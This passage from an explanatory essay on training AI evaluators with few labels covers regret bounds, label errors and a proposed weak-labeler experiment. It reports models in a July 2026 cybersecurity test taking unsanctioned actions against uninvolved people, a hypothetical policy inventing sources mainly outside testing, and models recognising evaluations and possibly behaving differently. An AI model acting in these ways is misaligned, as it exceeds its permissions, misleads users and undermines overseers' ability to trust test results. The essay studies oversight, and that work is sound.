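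Suppose the worst decision causes a loss of 1 unit, retraining takes effect after 10 decisions, and the system makes a million decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the shortfall is at most 10,000 units, or 0.01 units per decision. Over 100 million decisions, this limit falls to 0.001 units per decision. But if a single decision can cause a loss of 10 million units, the limit over a million decisions is 100,000 units per decision, which is too high to be reassuring.

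Quick adaptation helps in this setting because halving the delay halves the limit. The formula has been proved for convex losses, which have no misleading low points where training can get stuck. Neural network losses aren't convex, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect a similar result for them.

The argument also assumes that labels are correct. It begins by supposing that developers could compute the true value of every decision, and Christiano isolates the low-stakes case to concentrate on finding a good enough substitute for that value. Low stakes therefore reduce the need to anticipate new behavior, but they don't help labelers recognize mistakes. If labels are right 40% of the time, frequent retraining makes the evaluator more reliably wrong. Christiano warns that even if every big change had to happen in thousands of tiny steps, the situation could still deteriorate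 badly if people didn't understand the steps.

If a single mistake can be catastrophic, adapting afterwards is too late, even with perfect labels. Developers can come to depend on luck, as in July 2026, when models in a cybersecurity test took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted, so it could still investigate and improve its safeguards. It concluded that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

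The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that can block a model's actions. If a single wrong approval could do irreversible damage, a developer needs an evaluator that is ready before the model acts, as well as other limits on what the model can do. Few-shot adaptation is better suited to essays and summaries, where labels from early mistakes can prevent many more later.

### Behavior missing from the labeled outputs

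Christiano's argument relies on training with the decisions the policy faces in use. If developers collect labels in a separate test, the policy may behave differently there. Suppose it invents sources in 5% of its answers to customers but almost never during testing. The evaluator would then learn almost nothing about invented sources, even if every label on the test answers were correct.

Ordinary training can produce such a split, at least under artificial conditions. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* starts from the idea that a language model can behave like a mixture of policies, with cues in the prompt determining which one it uses. Training may then change which policy the model uses without changing what any of them does. For example, if one policy answers well only when a question has tag A and another only when it has tag B, rewarding good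 answers to questions with tag A favors the first policy and makes answers to questions with tag B worse.

The researchers used imitation training to create a mixture of policies and then applied reinforcement learning. In one setting, the same questions appeared with two different formatting tags, and training on questions with either tag drove performance on questions with the other to zero. They describe the setup as deliberately simple and say it may not resemble failures that arise naturally. But to an evaluator refreshed only on outputs from the training format, the policy would have appeared to keep improving.

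A policy could also respond to signs that it is being tested. Current models often recognize that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI warns more generally in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that warning, add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

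Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does in it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) uses the term evaluation invariance for how far a model's behavior stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness that it could connect to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, labels from that test will make both the model and its evaluator look more reliable than they are.

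The best way to keep a model from behaving differently on the outputs that people will label is to choose those outputs at random from real use, after the model has produced them. Nothing then distinguishes them beforehand. Nie and colleagues already draw much of their data from deployed models, though for other reasons. Random sampling from real use doesn't work for an unreleased model, and it supplies labels only after the behavior has reached users, so it mainly suits low-stakes uses.

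### A test with weaker labelers

To find out how much correct labels matter, researchers could use questions whose answers they know but their labelers don't. A strong policy would write the outputs, and weaker models or people without the relevant training would label them. The policy should outscore the labelers on the task by much more than 1 or 2 points. The outputs should include several kinds of new behavior, including some that the labelers mostly get right and some that they mostly get wrong. The researchers would use the answer key to measure the labelers' accuracy on each kind.

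A meta-trained evaluator and an ordinary one with the same pretraining would then adapt using 64, 256 or 1,024 of these labels, spread over all the kinds of behavior. A third evaluator would get a written standard instead of labels. All three would judge new pairs, and the researchers would score their judgments against the hidden answers.

The researchers would repeat the adaptation with two other sets of labels for the same pairs. One set would be entirely correct, to show how much accuracy the evaluators lose by learning from the weak labels. The other would contain as many mistakes as the weak labels, but spread at random over all the pairs. If random mistakes reduce accuracy only a little and the labelers' own mistakes reduce it a lot, collecting more labels from the same people won't help.

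The most informative pairs are those that the labelers mostly get wrong. Suppose an evaluator ranks 60% of these pairs correctly before adapting, 40% after 64 labels and 15% after 1,024. It is learning the labelers' mistakes, and if a meta-trained evaluator falls to 15% after fewer labels than an ordinary one, meta-training has made the problem worse. But if an evaluator stays at 60% or improves while adapting to the same labels, its earlier training has outweighed the labelers' mistakes, and people could use it to oversee a model somewhat more capable than themselves.

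Another version would collect all the labels in a setting that the policy can recognize, then test the evaluators on the policy's outputs in other settings. The researchers should also repeat the main test with increasingly large gaps in ability between the labelers and the policy. They can score evaluators only on questions that someone has managed to answer, so for a model more capable than every available labeler, a developer would have to extrapolate from how the evaluators' scores changed as the gap grew.
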